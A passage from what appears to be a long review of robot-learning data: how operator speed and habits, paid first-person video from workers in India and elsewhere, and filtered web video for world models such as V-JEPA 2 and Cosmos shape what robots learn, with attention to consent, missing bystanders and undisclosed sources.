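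The team trained a second network to predict the typical speed from the camera images. For each training example, they then chose the stretch of the demonstration whose length best matched that speed and resampled it to the standard length, without changing the path. They rejected the simpler option of using one speed for everything because some moments, such as lining up a plug, require slow movement.

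On four tasks with a real robot, the correction raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, about the same gain as from using 2.5 times as much pre-training data. These scores give partial credit, so they aren't success rates. Pouring water improved from 0.20 to 0.32, but wiping a table only from 0.66 to 0.70. The correction helped most when demonstrations were scarce. With 15 demonstrations of making a sandwich, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.52.

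This is good evidence that inconsistent speed makes imitation harder. It is weaker evidence that projects should hire fewer or more similar operators, because the experiment changed the speeds, not the people, and one person's speed also varies between attempts. The method also keeps only the speed differences that the network can predict from the images. If an operator slows down because the soup is hot, but the images don't show that, the correction averages out some of that slowing. Shi and colleagues say the method doesn't suit tasks such as table tennis, where changes of speed are essential.

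### What novice operators see

An operator's movements also depend on what they can see, which may differ from the policy's input. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026), 18 novices controlled a simulated five-fingered hand to put a mug in a box. Six saw the hand's real shape, six saw only coloured points at its fingertips and joints, and six saw the same points with only the thumb and index finger in colour. Each novice made 100 attempts.

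The team then trained two types of policy on 100 successful demonstrations from each group, repeating this with five random samples. One type received a cloud of 3D points from a depth camera and the joint positions. The other received the points on the hand and two points on the mug.

| What the operators saw | Successful demonstrations | Depth-camera policy | Hand-point policy |
|---|---|---|---|
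| Real shape of the hand | 320 of 600 | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| Points, all coloured | 352 of 600 | 54.0% | 53.7% |
| Points, thumb and index finger coloured | 441 of 600 | 46.3% | 57.3% |

The policy columns show how often each policy succeeded within 400 steps, or 20 seconds. The group that found the task easiest produced the worst data for one type of policy and the best for the other, though it led by only one percentage point in the second case. Four experts who saw the real hand succeeded in 360 of 400 attempts, and policies trained on their demonstrations succeeded 62.0% and 70.0% of the time.

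Each group had only six people, so a few talented novices could account for much of the difference. Success rates varied widely within groups, and the team ran no statistical tests comparing the groups. The two types of policy also differ in more than their input. The safest conclusion is that the number of successful demonstrations is a poor guide to how well a policy will learn from them, which matters to companies that pay or rank their operators by output.

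The team drew demonstrations at random from each group's successes, so a novice who succeeded 90 times contributed about three times as many as one who succeeded 30 times. The policies therefore learned mostly from the more skilful novices.

### Tracing failures to single demonstrations

When a trained robot fails, it is usually hard to tell which demonstrations were responsible. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate this with influence functions, which predict how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. They run the policy $m$ times and give each demonstration $\xi$ a score:

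$$\hat{\Psi}(\xi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{R_i}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau_i}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)$$

$R_i$ is 1 if test run $\tau_i$ succeeded and −1 if it failed, and $H$ is the number of steps. For each action $a'$ that the policy took in situation $s'$, $\psi$ estimates how much more likely that action would have become if the operator's action $a$ in situation $s$ had counted for more in training. A demonstration that encouraged the actions in failed runs gets a negative score, and engineers can remove it. They don't have to retrain the policy for each demonstration to get these scores, and 25 runs were enough in the team's tests on real robots.

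In one test, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. In two-thirds of the demonstrations the robot slid the bin into place, and in the rest it picked the bin up and put it down. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, a change the cameras couldn't show, so that sliding became unreliable. A policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and failed every time. Training on data selected by CUPID raised success to 84–88%.

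Methods that select demonstrations for quality did badly here. They favour consistent movements, so they rated the more varied pick-and-place demonstrations as worse. The resulting policies went back to sliding.

CUPID also showed that a policy had learned to rely on background colour. A robot had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if the book was free and vertically if another lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls happened more often against a white background. The policy therefore often pulled horizontally against white, even when that made the upper book fall. Selecting the data with CUPID raised the success rate from 44% to 84%.

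How many demonstrations to remove depends on the task. In simulated tests, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for lifting a cube, while removing almost any demonstration made another task harder to learn. Human ratings weren't a reliable guide to which demonstrations to keep, since policies trained on the highest-rated ones were often less successful than those trained on CUPID's selection.

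### What the diversity scores measure

Several recent scores try to measure a dataset's variety before anyone trains a policy on it. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Assessment for Embodied Intelligence*, calculate a "diversity entropy" from the first, middle and last images of each demonstration:

$$\hat{H}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}K(x_i,x_j)\right)$$

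$N$ is the number of demonstrations, $x_i$ represents the three images from demonstration $i$, and the similarity $K$ is 1 for identical demonstrations and close to 0 for very different ones. The score reaches its maximum, $\ln N$, when no two demonstrations are alike, because each is then similar only to itself.

Austin Buds scored lowest of the 21 datasets, at 3.912, which the paper interprets as limited variability. But the highest possible score is the natural log of the number of demonstrations, and Austin Buds, with 50 demonstrations, reached it ($\ln 50 \approx 3.912$). The top dataset, with 87,212 demonstrations, scored 11.372 out of a possible 11.376. For most of the datasets, the score reflects little more than the number of demonstrations. A clear exception is a set of 435 door openings, which scored 5.27 out of a possible 6.08, the same as about 194 completely different demonstrations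 would score.

*Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues, 2026) compares whole demonstrations instead of a few images. It treats each demonstration as a path through the recorded images, robot positions and actions, and describes the path's shape with a mathematical tool called the signature. An entropy calculated from these signatures indicates roughly how many distinct paths a dataset contains. A hundred identical demonstrations count as one, while 50 copies each of two different demonstrations count as two.

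Subsets with higher entropy produced more successful policies, with correlations between 0.74 and 1.00. But larger subsets also tend to have higher entropy, so part of this is the benefit of more data. In three of four tests on a real robot, training on a varied subset worked better than training on all the data. In one test, the selection evened out the starting positions of a marker pen, which had mostly been on the robot's left. In another, it failed to distinguish five lighting conditions.

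By definition, the signature doesn't change when the same path is followed at a different speed, although the recorded actions may still carry some trace of speed. So this score largely ignores differences in speed between operators, which Shi and colleagues found to be the most harmful kind. That may be appropriate if the aim is to find different ways of doing a task.

None of these scores accounts for who the operators were. Data from one person working in 500 kitchens would probably score much higher than data from 500 people who each did the same task in one kitchen. A score based on movement might reflect some of those people's habits, but a developer couldn't use it to distinguish 20 operators from one operator with 20 habits. That would require an anonymous operator code with each demonstration, and preferably also the operator's experience, dominant hand and instructions. The codes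 would at least let a developer check whether most of the data came from a few people.

### Which differences to keep

Removing individual variation seems most likely to help when the variation has no visible cause and doesn't affect the result, as with most differences in speed. Removing differences in strategy is riskier. In the recycling-bin test, nothing in the original demonstrations showed that picking up the bin would later be the better method. CUPID identified it only because the team tested the policy on the altered bin. A company that selects its data using tests in its own laboratory could discard a method that customers will need.

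Rules for operators carry the same risk, and their effect is harder to undo. If every BusyBox operator nudges the knob with a closed gripper, the data will contain no demonstration of gripping it, and later selection or reweighting can't add one. That may not matter for this knob, but a stiffer one might need to be gripped.

Labelling demonstrations is often better than deleting them. Physical Intelligence labelled quality and speed for π0.7, and a project could also label the strategy, so that the policy learns both ways of moving the bin without confusing them. Somebody would still have to decide which differences to label, and a habit that seems trivial to a robotics researcher may matter to the person standing next to the robot.

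### Conduct towards other people

The tasks in these studies involve mugs, books, bins and wires, and they are scored on whether the object ended up in the right place. The studies are useful evidence about motor style, but they do not measure how a robot treats people. They do not show whether operators differ in how close they bring a robot's arm to someone, whether they wait for a person to finish, or whether they move other people's belongings without asking.

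The methods for cleaning up motor style could handle such differences badly. If some operators hand over a knife slowly with the handle first, and others do it quickly with the blade first, both handovers succeed and would get the same score for success. Evening out the speed would make the careful operators' handovers faster, and a quality filter would rank whichever group moved more consistently higher.

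CUPID's formula doesn't require $R_i$ to mean success, though. It could be a rating from the person who received the knife, and the method might then identify which demonstrations led to an alarming handover. Agia and colleagues didn't test this, which would require demonstrations with other people present and ratings from the kinds of people the robot will eventually work around.

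## First-person video from paid workers

Teleoperation is slow and requires a robot, so developers increasingly pay people to wear a camera on their heads while doing ordinary work. This egocentric video shows how people use their hands in kitchens, workshops and factories, where other people are often around. It could also show a robot how to behave near other people, but collectors often keep the wearer's hands and cut everyone else from the footage.

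### Who wears the cameras

Ego4D, a research collection from 2022, contains 3,670 hours of video of daily life. Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* (2025) contains 27 times as many hours of manual labour. Lightwheel AI's *EgoStandard* is planned to reach 90,000 hours. According to one estimate in The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026), robotics laboratories may spend over $1.5 billion in three years on 100 million to a billion hours of footage, or roughly $1.50 to $15 an hour.

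Much of the filming happens in India, where wages are low. Hürriyet Daily News' *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* describes a housewife, Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, who straps a smartphone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes. She earns 250 rupees (just over two dollars) per hour of video. AFP (2026) reported that one supplier in Andhra Pradesh has 2,000 contributors and sells recordings to about a dozen larger data firms. In Bengaluru, a staffing company pays market vendors to wear cameras at work. *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava, 2026) describes a grocer whose camera also filmed customers handing over money. Thousands of Indian factory workers wear cameras too, according to DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026).

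Zhou (2026) reports in *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* that China's robotics industry is also mobilising large numbers of people to collect data. The Chinese retailer JD recruited people to record *EgoLive* (2026), a dataset of 1,680 hours of video covering 346 tasks, including work in home services, shops and pharmacies. A typical video lasts one to three minutes and shows a single activity.

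Pay affects who appears in the footage. A textile worker interviewed in NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) earns $90 a month for working six days a week, from about nine to six, which is less than 40 cents an hour. Filming chores pays $2 an hour, more than five times as much. That rate would attract far fewer Americans, so a buyer offering one price worldwide would mostly get footage of kitchens in poorer countries. Objectways, a data company in the southern Indian city of Karur, avoids this by also paying Americans to film their housework, because most of its clients for such video are in the United States.

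### What the wearers knew

Shoba Kirubakaran, a textile worker, packs aprons in a factory in Karur. When NPR visited, it was the third time somebody had told her to put on a GoPro. She learned from the reporters that the recordings were for training robots. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said.

The India Forum article, which openDemocracy first published, draws on interviews with 20 garment workers at two factories in Delhi's industrial belt. The workers wore head cameras for about two weeks in spring 2026, and each received a carton of mango drink as compensation. Nobody explained why they were wearing the cameras. At one factory, personnel staff said the footage would show clients the quality of the clothes. Some workers opened the cameras, played the memory cards on their phones and found recordings of voices as well as hands.

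The startup that supplied the cameras, Egolab, offered factories free reports on how workers spent their time. A sample report included the complaint that "51% of idle time is socialising". Egolab wrote in its sales material that workers could opt out, but the workers said supervisors repeatedly told them to put the cameras back on. Build AI, which bought Egolab around this time, had released Egocentric-100K the year before, so the Delhi footage came too late for that dataset.

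*HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026), which documents a dataset from the San Francisco company Hub Labs, describes a very different arrangement, in which all 12,227 contributors filmed themselves at work, agreed to the use of their recordings for AI and robotics, and were paid. The first release, described in November 2026, has 10,124 hours of recordings. The datasheet doesn't give the amount paid, and it is the company's own account, whereas the Delhi and Karur accounts come from the workers.

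### How filming changes what people do

People who resent wearing a camera record different things from people who choose to wear one. In Delhi, workers quietly stopped wearing the cameras, or kept taking them off and putting them back on to make the footage useless. Many left them off after going to the toilet. A manager said no worker wore the camera for a full eight-hour shift.

This is good evidence that filming affected which moments were recorded, but there is much less evidence about how people behaved while the camera was running. A tailor whose employer receives reports about socialising has a reason to talk less, and someone paid for each hour of chores might work slowly or choose easy jobs. None of these reports measures the size of either effect, because none compares the same people with and without a camera.

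HubEgo's contributors chose when to record, and the median contributor supplied only 21 minutes. They may have tidied up first or taken more care than usual. Software then kept only the parts in which their hands were doing the named task, and it estimates that 97% of the remaining time is spent on that task. The workers in Delhi had far less choice, but both arrangements leave out much of the time when people rest, chat or wait for somebody.

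### From a head camera to a robot's hand

A robot can't directly copy a video of someone slicing mangoes. The developer first has to work out how the hands moved, which is harder when the camera moves too. If a cook wearing the camera holds a cup still and looks to the right, the cup moves left in the picture.

Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues (2026), in *EgoVerse*, solve this by tracking both the hands and the head. Software estimates the position of 21 points on each hand, then converts the hand's future positions to the camera's viewpoint at the present moment:

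$$a_{t+i}=(T_t)^{-1}\,T_{t+i}\,p_{t+i}$$

Here $p_{t+i}$ is the hand's position relative to the camera $i$ steps from now, and $T_{t+i}$ converts it to a position in the room. The inverse of $T_t$ then expresses that position relative to where the camera is now. For the cook with the cup, the head movement cancels out, so the hand correctly stays still. The resulting path is the action label, much as an operator's commands are in teleoperation.

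Many robots have a two-fingered gripper, so developers also have to simplify the hand. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ego4WAM*, use the tips of the thumb and index finger:

$$p=\tfrac{1}{2}(p_{\text{thumb}}+p_{\text{index}}),\qquad g=\lVert p_{\text{thumb}}-p_{\text{index}}\rVert$$

The gripper's position $p$ is halfway between the two fingertips, and its opening $g$ is the distance between them. Other points on the hand help determine which way the gripper faces. A person might steady a bowl with the little finger while picking up a spoon, but the gripper label wouldn't show that. Objectways avoids part of the problem by having some workers film themselves holding robot-like claws. One man used them to screw bottle lids on and off, a task the company repeats about 100 times.

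People also move faster than teleoperated robots, so Punamiya and colleagues treat one second of human movement as equivalent to 1.5 seconds of robot movement. They train one policy on both kinds of data, with equal numbers of human and robot examples at each training step. With ten hours of human video and two hours of robot data, an hour of robot data would count five times as much as an hour of human video.

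Hand tracking often fails, for example when an object hides the fingers. Sun and colleagues gathered about 12,000 hours of video with usable hand movements and ten times as much without them. A world model can still learn from the video without them by predicting the next frames. A network can also infer "latent" actions by comparing successive frames and summarising the change as a code. A small amount of robot data later connects these codes to real commands. DreamDojo, a robot world model from NVIDIA, learned in this way from about 44,000 hours of first-person human video, 12 times as much as in Ego4D.

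These methods differ in how directly a robot can learn a person's habits. EgoVerse trains a policy to reproduce the path of the hand, so the policy could also reproduce a habit of reaching across somebody's plate. A model that only predicts video might learn to predict the habit in other people, while the robot's own movements come mainly from robot data.

### When human video helps a robot

An hour of human video can improve a robot's performance more than an extra hour of robot data. Amirian and colleagues cite an earlier project, EgoMimic, in which two hours of robot data plus one hour of human video scored 128 points, while three hours of robot data scored 74. But newer experiments suggest that the gain depends heavily on how closely the video matches the robot's task.

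Punamiya and colleagues ran the same experiment in several laboratories with three different robots. The robots put objects into a container, placed a cup on a saucer or loaded a grocery bag. For each task, the team added ten hours of human video to the robot's demonstrations. Eight hours came from other laboratories' versions of the task, and two showed people using the same objects as the robot in the same setting. The added video generally improved performance by up to 30%, including with unfamiliar objects and in unfamiliar places.

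Neither the eight hours of varied video nor the two hours of matched video helped much alone. The robot improved with two hours of each, and improved further as the varied video increased to eight hours. The team interprets this to mean that the matched video anchors the learning, so that the policy can make use of the varied video.

One robot got worse at loading groceries when videos of people were added to its training. The people opened the bag with both hands and then put things in. The robot couldn't easily do that, so its operators had used one gripper to prop the bag open and the other to load it. The policy may have got worse because it was learning two conflicting methods. The team didn't test this by retraining the robot on videos of people loading the bag the robot's way, but if the explanation is right, this is a clear case of a normal human habit being wrong for a robot.

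*Ego4WAM* gives more detail on what matching can achieve. Sun and colleagues used 300 robot demonstrations to teach a two-armed robot to put objects into a basket. It succeeded 60% of the time in familiar conditions, 10% with new objects and never in a new scene. Adding human demonstrations with the new objects raised success with them to 60%, and adding human demonstrations in the new scene raised success there to 20%. Because people had demonstrated the task with the same objects that were new to the robot, the result shows that human demonstrations can fill a specific gap in the robot's experience, but it is weaker evidence about objects that nobody has filmed. All the success rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests that each is based on few attempts.

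Human video also replaced some robot data. The robot did much worse with 100 robot demonstrations of folding a cloth than with 300, but adding 500 human demonstrations raised its success rate to between 60% and 80%, depending on the conditions. With only 20 robot demonstrations, the same human video wasn't enough to reach that range until the robot also had broader training on many other tasks. That training included about 90 hours of robot data, some of it towel folding, so the improvement didn't come from human video alone.

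The team tested the larger, unmatched collection on RoboDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks:

| Training before the benchmark's own demonstrations | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 3.15% |
| Video with hand movements, plus some robot data | 6.42% |
| Video alone | 9.45% |
| Video alone, then video with hand movements and robot data | 10.78% |

Video without any action labels tripled the success rate, and letting the policy use the model's predictions of future frames raised it to 14.35%. The rows aren't entirely comparable, because the video-only stage used 15,000 hours and the stage with hand movements used 12,000. Even the best system in the comparison, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in only 22.5% of attempts.

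Extra hours of video didn't all help equally. When Sun and colleagues went from 1,000 to 4,000 hours of the same 500 common tasks, success on the benchmark's generalisation tests rose from 5.0% to 7.8%. When they instead expanded to 6,000 tasks and 12,000 hours, it rose only to 7.0%, and success on tasks requiring precision fell. The total hours in a dataset, such as DreamDojo's 44,000, are therefore a poor guide to how much a robot will gain from it.

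In *Ego Guidance* (2026), a policy trained on robot data plus all 3,976 hours of raw Ego4D video did slightly worse than one trained on robot data alone. Adding only the clips with a steady camera and a visible hand, 975 hours in total, made it slightly better. Amirian and colleagues note that the differences are only about one or two percentage points. The filter makes sense for teaching a robot to grasp things, but it would also discard video from someone standing back with their hands at their sides to let another person past.

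### The people, places and jobs on record

The main datasets cover very different kinds of life. Most of the figures here come from Amirian and colleagues' comparison:

| Dataset | Hours | Who | Where | Activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego4D | 3,670 | 931 people | 74 locations in nine countries | Daily life |
| EgoVerse | 1,362 | 2,087 people | 240 scenes | Six shared tasks, plus cooking, cleaning, packing and crafts |
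| EgoLive | 1,680 | Recruited operators | Real workplaces and homes | 346 tasks, including home services and retail |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | About 14,200 workers | Factories | Manual labour |
| HubEgo-100K, first release | 10,124 | 12,227 people | Their own workplaces and homes | 56 types of task, mostly trades |

The number of workers in Egocentric-100K is an estimate based on its reported average of 7.06 hours per worker, or roughly one shift. Its videos are sorted by factory and worker. HubEgo gives each contributor an anonymous code, and according to those codes, nobody supplied more than 0.22% of its hours.

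HubEgo's release leaves out the contributors' locations, ages and genders. Removing these details protects the contributors, but it also prevents developers from finding out whose habits the dataset contains, or even how many countries they come from. Only 17% of the hours show households, and another 27% show trades carried out in homes, such as sewing or repairs. The company also balanced the hours across types of task, so they don't reflect how often people do each one.

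EgoVerse is imbalanced in a different way. According to its documentation, two industry partners supplied about 94% of its hours, and one of them alone supplied 76%. But the robot experiments used only the 75 hours that academic laboratories recorded under shared rules. Punamiya and colleagues' results are therefore evidence about carefully matched demonstrations by laboratory volunteers or staff, not about what the much larger industrial collection would teach a robot.

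The same team tested whether filming more people helps. With two hours of T-shirt folding filmed in one place, a model trained on 16 people predicted an unfamiliar person's movements better than a model trained on one. But for placing a cup on a saucer, four people gave slightly better results than eight in one comparison. Filming in more places helped more reliably. These tests measured predictions of human movement, not a robot's success, but they suggest that a model trained on a few people learns some of their personal habits.

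### Where the other people went

HubEgo's privacy software checks a frame every two to six seconds for children, other people's faces and private documents. It cuts any footage where it finds them, along with the five seconds before and after. The company also removed all sound and any care task performed on another person. Of the 10,124 hours left, about six minutes (0.1 hours) are labelled "Human Interaction & Handoffs".

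That figure slightly overstates the gap because a model assigned each clip a single label and nobody checked the labels by hand. A clip of a plumber who briefly passes someone a wrench would count under repairs. But faces are removed from those clips too. The filter is also meant to remove every child who walks into the kitchen, so reweighting can't restore such scenes.

EgoVerse's descriptions of its industrial footage have a similar emphasis. Punamiya and colleagues list the 20 most common verbs in each of six areas of work, including cooking, cleaning and laundry. "Pick", "place" and "scrub" are near the top, while "give", "wait" and "ask" don't appear in any list. Annotators described what people's hands did, so they may not have recorded waiting when it happened, but a model trained on the descriptions wouldn't learn the word "wait" from them.

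Some datasets do include other people. *IndEgo* (Chavan, Imgrund and colleagues, 2025) contains about 197 hours of first-person video of industrial work, with a particular focus on two workers doing a job together. This makes it a much better source for learning how people share a task, but colleagues at a workbench are a limited guide to how people behave around a toddler or a guest.

### What a home robot might take as normal

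No study described here tested how a robot trained on first-person video treats people. The robots handled cups, cloth, groceries and bread, and one passed a flower from one of its own hands to the other. The studies measured how the training affected task completion, so any effect on the robots' conduct toward people is only plausible so far.

Build AI's cameras recorded one factory during normal operations and without sound, according to Voxel51's *Egocentric 10K Subset*. A robot that learned mainly from such video might expect a person to finish one item and immediately start the next. At home, someone washing up may stop to answer the door or talk to a child, and a robot that expected steady work might reach into the sink at the wrong moment. Punamiya and colleagues adjust the speed by slowing every human movement by the same factor, but this doesn't restore the pauses that an editor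 removed.

Recordings of staged chores leave out the people the chores are for. Objectways has built a three-bedroom house on one floor of its offices, where NPR watched a woman chop onions in a fake kitchen. Such a recording can teach a robot to hold a knife and an onion, but presumably nobody is waiting for dinner, and nobody owns the towels in the model bathroom or minds how they are folded. A robot trained on these recordings could learn that it is normal to move whatever is in the way without asking whose it is.

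An Objectways employee gave NPR another hypothetical example of a local habit causing problems elsewhere. Many Indians eat from stainless steel plates, and a robot that learned to grip those firmly might smash an American's ceramic plate. A robot is unlikely to learn that mistake from ordinary video, which doesn't record how hard someone squeezes. Video does show how people put plates down and stack them, so a robot might more easily learn to drop a plate the last centimetre onto the pile.

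The lack of bystanders seems the most serious problem for a home robot, because it affects safety and more footage of the same kind won't fix it. If nobody walks into the kitchen in the training video, the model has no examples of a cook turning a pan handle away from a child. The findings on matching suggest that even a few hours of such scenes could be useful if the people in them do the same tasks as the robot, though that is an extrapolation from tests with objects. To record these scenes properly, a company would need permission from everyone in the room, and from the parents of any children. It would also have to pay for time when the wearer's hands are idle, which current filters discard.

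## Web video whose sources are not disclosed

Some makers of worn-camera datasets publish a datasheet describing who filmed what. Developers of general world models, which learn from far larger collections of web video, tend to disclose less. Other companies can build policies, simulators and tests on these models, so what one model learns from the web about how people behave could end up in many machines.

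Meta's V-JEPA 2 and NVIDIA's Cosmos are two of the best-known models trained on web video. Meta names every dataset it used, while NVIDIA describes most of its sources only in general terms. Neither company's papers break down the web video by country or by who appears in it.

### What V-JEPA 2 learned from

V-JEPA 2 learns by filling in hidden parts of a video. It doesn't draw the missing pixels but predicts a compressed description of them, and training minimises the error:

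$$S=\lVert P(E(x),m)-E(y)\rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the video with parts hidden, $y$ is the complete video and $m$ marks the hidden parts. The encoder $E$ turns video into lists of numbers, and the predictor $P$ predicts the numbers for the hidden parts. $S$ adds up the differences between the predicted and actual numbers.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, list five sources:

| Source | Content | Hours | Share of training examples |
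|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | Short first-person clips | 168 | 5.6% |
| Kinetics | Clips of human actions | 614 | 18.8% |
| HowTo100M | YouTube tutorials | 134,000 | 31.8% |
| YT-Temporal-1B | General YouTube video | 1.6 million | 18.8% |
| ImageNet | Still images | – | 25.0% |

V-JEPA 2 got as many training examples from the 614 hours of Kinetics as from the huge general YouTube collection, and it got more from tutorials than from either. The usual description of the model, that it learned from over a million hours of video, is therefore a poor guide to what shaped it. People who make tutorials perform a task for an audience and probably cut most of the mistakes and waiting.

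The team also filtered the general YouTube video. They cut it into 316 million scenes, sorted these into 1.5 million clusters of similar images, and compared the clusters with four smaller, hand-built datasets of human activities. They kept a cluster only if at least one clip from those datasets matched it, which left about 210,000 clusters. Each cluster $c$ then got a weight:

$$w_c=\sum_d w_d\,\frac{N_{d,c}}{N_d}$$

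$N_{d,c}/N_d$ is the share of dataset $d$ that falls into the cluster, and $w_d$ is the importance of that dataset, which was 0.7 for Kinetics. If 1% of Kinetics clips fall into a cluster and nothing from the other datasets does, the cluster gets a weight of 0.7%, however many YouTube scenes it contains. The mix of activities therefore reflects the choices of the researchers who built Kinetics more than what people upload. Scenes unlike any in the four datasets get a weight of zero.

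Filtering raised the average score on six recognition tests by 1.4 points. But three of those tests use datasets that guided the filtering (Kinetics and two others), so some improvement was to be expected. The tests can't show whether the model got worse at scenes the filter removed. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), which introduced the first V-JEPA, had already suggested that datasets for video models were too constrained and lacked visual diversity.

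### What NVIDIA discloses about Cosmos

NVIDIA has described three generations of Cosmos, in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) and *Cosmos 3* (2026):

| | Cosmos (January 2025) | Cosmos-Predict2.5 (2025) | Cosmos 3 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw video | 20 million hours | 35 million hours | 3 billion videos |
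| Clips kept for the first stage of training | About 100 million | About 200 million | 348 million |
| Sources | Proprietary datasets and public internet video | Proprietary datasets and open internet platforms | "Diverse data sources" |

NVIDIA gives more detail about what the videos show. In the first version of Cosmos, 20% showed nature, 16% hands and objects, 11% driving and 10% human movement. NVIDIA also says where some of the driving was recorded. Cosmos-Predict2.5 was trained partly on about 17,000 hours recorded by NVIDIA's own driving platform, in regions including the United States and Europe, and one driving dataset used for Cosmos 3 covers 14 regions.

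Cosmos 3 also learned from 61,300 hours of recordings with actions attached. NVIDIA names the public datasets behind the robot recordings, about 9% of the total. Two-thirds of the total comes from a proprietary collection of head-camera video, and NVIDIA doesn't describe the people who wore the cameras.

Even a full list of NVIDIA's video sources would not cover all the data that shaped Cosmos 3. The two versions released so far started from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-VL wrote the descriptions of the training videos. Some of what Cosmos 3 learned about how people behave may therefore come from data that Alibaba collected.

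### How quality filters select people

Cosmos-Predict2.5's filters kept only about 4% of more than 6 billion clips, compared with 30% for the first Cosmos. They removed clips that looked unattractive, blurred or distorted, had unsuitable motion, or contained too much added text. NVIDIA has good technical reasons for this filtering, since a model trained on video with blur or added text may reproduce both.

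But these flaws are probably more common in footage of some people and places than of others. Video shot by a professional with a tripod and good lighting will usually score higher than video of a crowded kitchen shot on an old phone. For the first Cosmos, NVIDIA filtered out video with abrupt camera motion, which it attributes mostly to hand-held cameras. A filter for added text may also remove news footage and subtitled video.

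Suppose a fifth of the raw clips come from cheap phones, and 1% of them pass the filters, compared with 4.75% of all other clips. Overall, 4% pass, as in Cosmos-Predict2.5, but the share from cheap phones falls from 20% to 5%. Nobody outside NVIDIA can check how realistic this invented example is, because the company doesn't publish pass rates for each kind of footage.

Other filters select scenes more directly. NVIDIA built an extra dataset to help Cosmos-Predict2.5 simulate human behaviour, and accepted a clip only if people appeared in more than 40% of the frames, somebody filled at least 3% of the picture, and no frame showed more than eight people. The eight-person limit rules out most busy crossings and station platforms. Crowds could still appear in the general training data, but the footage chosen for human behaviour mostly shows a few people close up.

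In Cosmos 3, 97.3% of the first-stage clips are widescreen (16:9), so very little of the video was filmed on phones held upright. A later stage kept speech only when it matched a visible face. That rule would remove an off-camera shout of "behind you!", although a robot should probably learn how people react to one.

Removing near-duplicate clips can make common behaviour seem rarer than it is. NVIDIA removes them to make the data more balanced and to discourage memorisation, and doing so cut the first Cosmos dataset by about 30%. If a filter keeps only ten of a thousand similar clips of people waiting at a kerb, waiting will be underrepresented. How much this matters depends on whether the filter removes mostly copies of the same video or clips of different people doing the same thing.

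The Cosmos 3 team did check for side effects in another part of its data, the questions and answers that teach the model to interpret images. A strict quality threshold would have kept only 46% of the examples and cut those for some skills much more than others, so for the first stage the team chose a lenient threshold that kept 78%. The same kind of check could compare how many clips survive filtering from different countries, or from crowded and empty places.

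NVIDIA also adds footage of difficult cases such as complex human movement, along with computer-generated people and warehouse scenes. This helps with rare situations, but simulated people behave the way their designers think people do. Nobody appears to have trained the same world model with and without these filters and compared its predictions about people, so the filters' effect on those predictions is plausible but unmeasured.

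### An audit of public datasets

Outsiders can at least examine the datasets that researchers publish. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) audited 3,916 of them (3,717 text, 95 speech and 104 video) for the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers. The team traced the material in each dataset to its original source by hand.

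YouTube, whose terms forbid outsiders to crawl the site, supplied 71% of the video data. About 99% of the video hours came from sources that restrict commercial use in some way, but only a third came from datasets whose own licences did so. Video creators have sued NVIDIA and OpenAI, alleging that the companies unlawfully trained on YouTube videos, so a company that names its sources may be giving evidence to potential plaintiffs.

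Organisations in North America and Europe made datasets containing 60% of the video hours, while those in Africa and South America made datasets containing less than 0.2%. The audit measured concentration among countries with the Gini index, which is 0 when all countries contribute equally and approaches 1 when a single country contributes everything. Video scored 0.74, the same score as if one of ten countries made 84% of the data and the other nine split the rest equally. More countries contribute than in 2013, but the concentration hasn't changed significantly.

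These figures show where the dataset makers have their headquarters. A Californian laboratory can download videos filmed in Lagos, so the audit is good evidence about who decides what to collect but weak evidence about whose behaviour the videos show.

The audit also missed a lot of video. The datasets it covered contain 1.13 million hours in total, less than YT-Temporal-1B has by itself. It dates from December 2024, so it can't cover recent collections such as Egocentric-100K, and no later audit of comparable scope seems to exist.

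### The French study of people in world models

In March 2026, the innovation laboratory of CNIL, the French data protection authority, published *Are there humans in world models?* (Chatellier, 2026), a study of what world models mean for the people they learn from. It relies largely on the plans of Yann LeCun, who worked on V-JEPA 2 at Meta and then founded the company AMI. LeCun wants models to learn from video, sound and touch, much as infants do, and has described YouTube videos as "easy to obtain" and "public". Chatellier adds "(sic)" after "public", presumably because the people in a video that anyone can watch may not have agreed to its use in training.

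Other possible sources include video games, robots and smart glasses. Like head cameras, glasses can record everyday tasks from the wearer's viewpoint, along with anyone the wearer looks at. The study found no information on how developers would collect data about touch.

*Data-hungry World Models* (Chatellier, 2026) applies CNIL's warnings about web scraping to video. Scraping affects huge numbers of people, including children, and makes it hard for anyone to have their data erased. People who know that companies collect whatever they post may also censor themselves, which would leave even less web video of what people do when they feel unobserved. European law requires developers to consider which personal data they need, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to learn from as much of the world as possible.

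The study does not settle whether sensory data counts as legally sensitive, or when, if ever, LeCun's kind of model will reach the market. It is forward-looking, mentions bias only briefly, and did not involve inspecting training data. It therefore contains no figures to answer the question in its title, though CNIL is better placed than most outsiders to ask a company for them.

### Robots that acted on stereotypes

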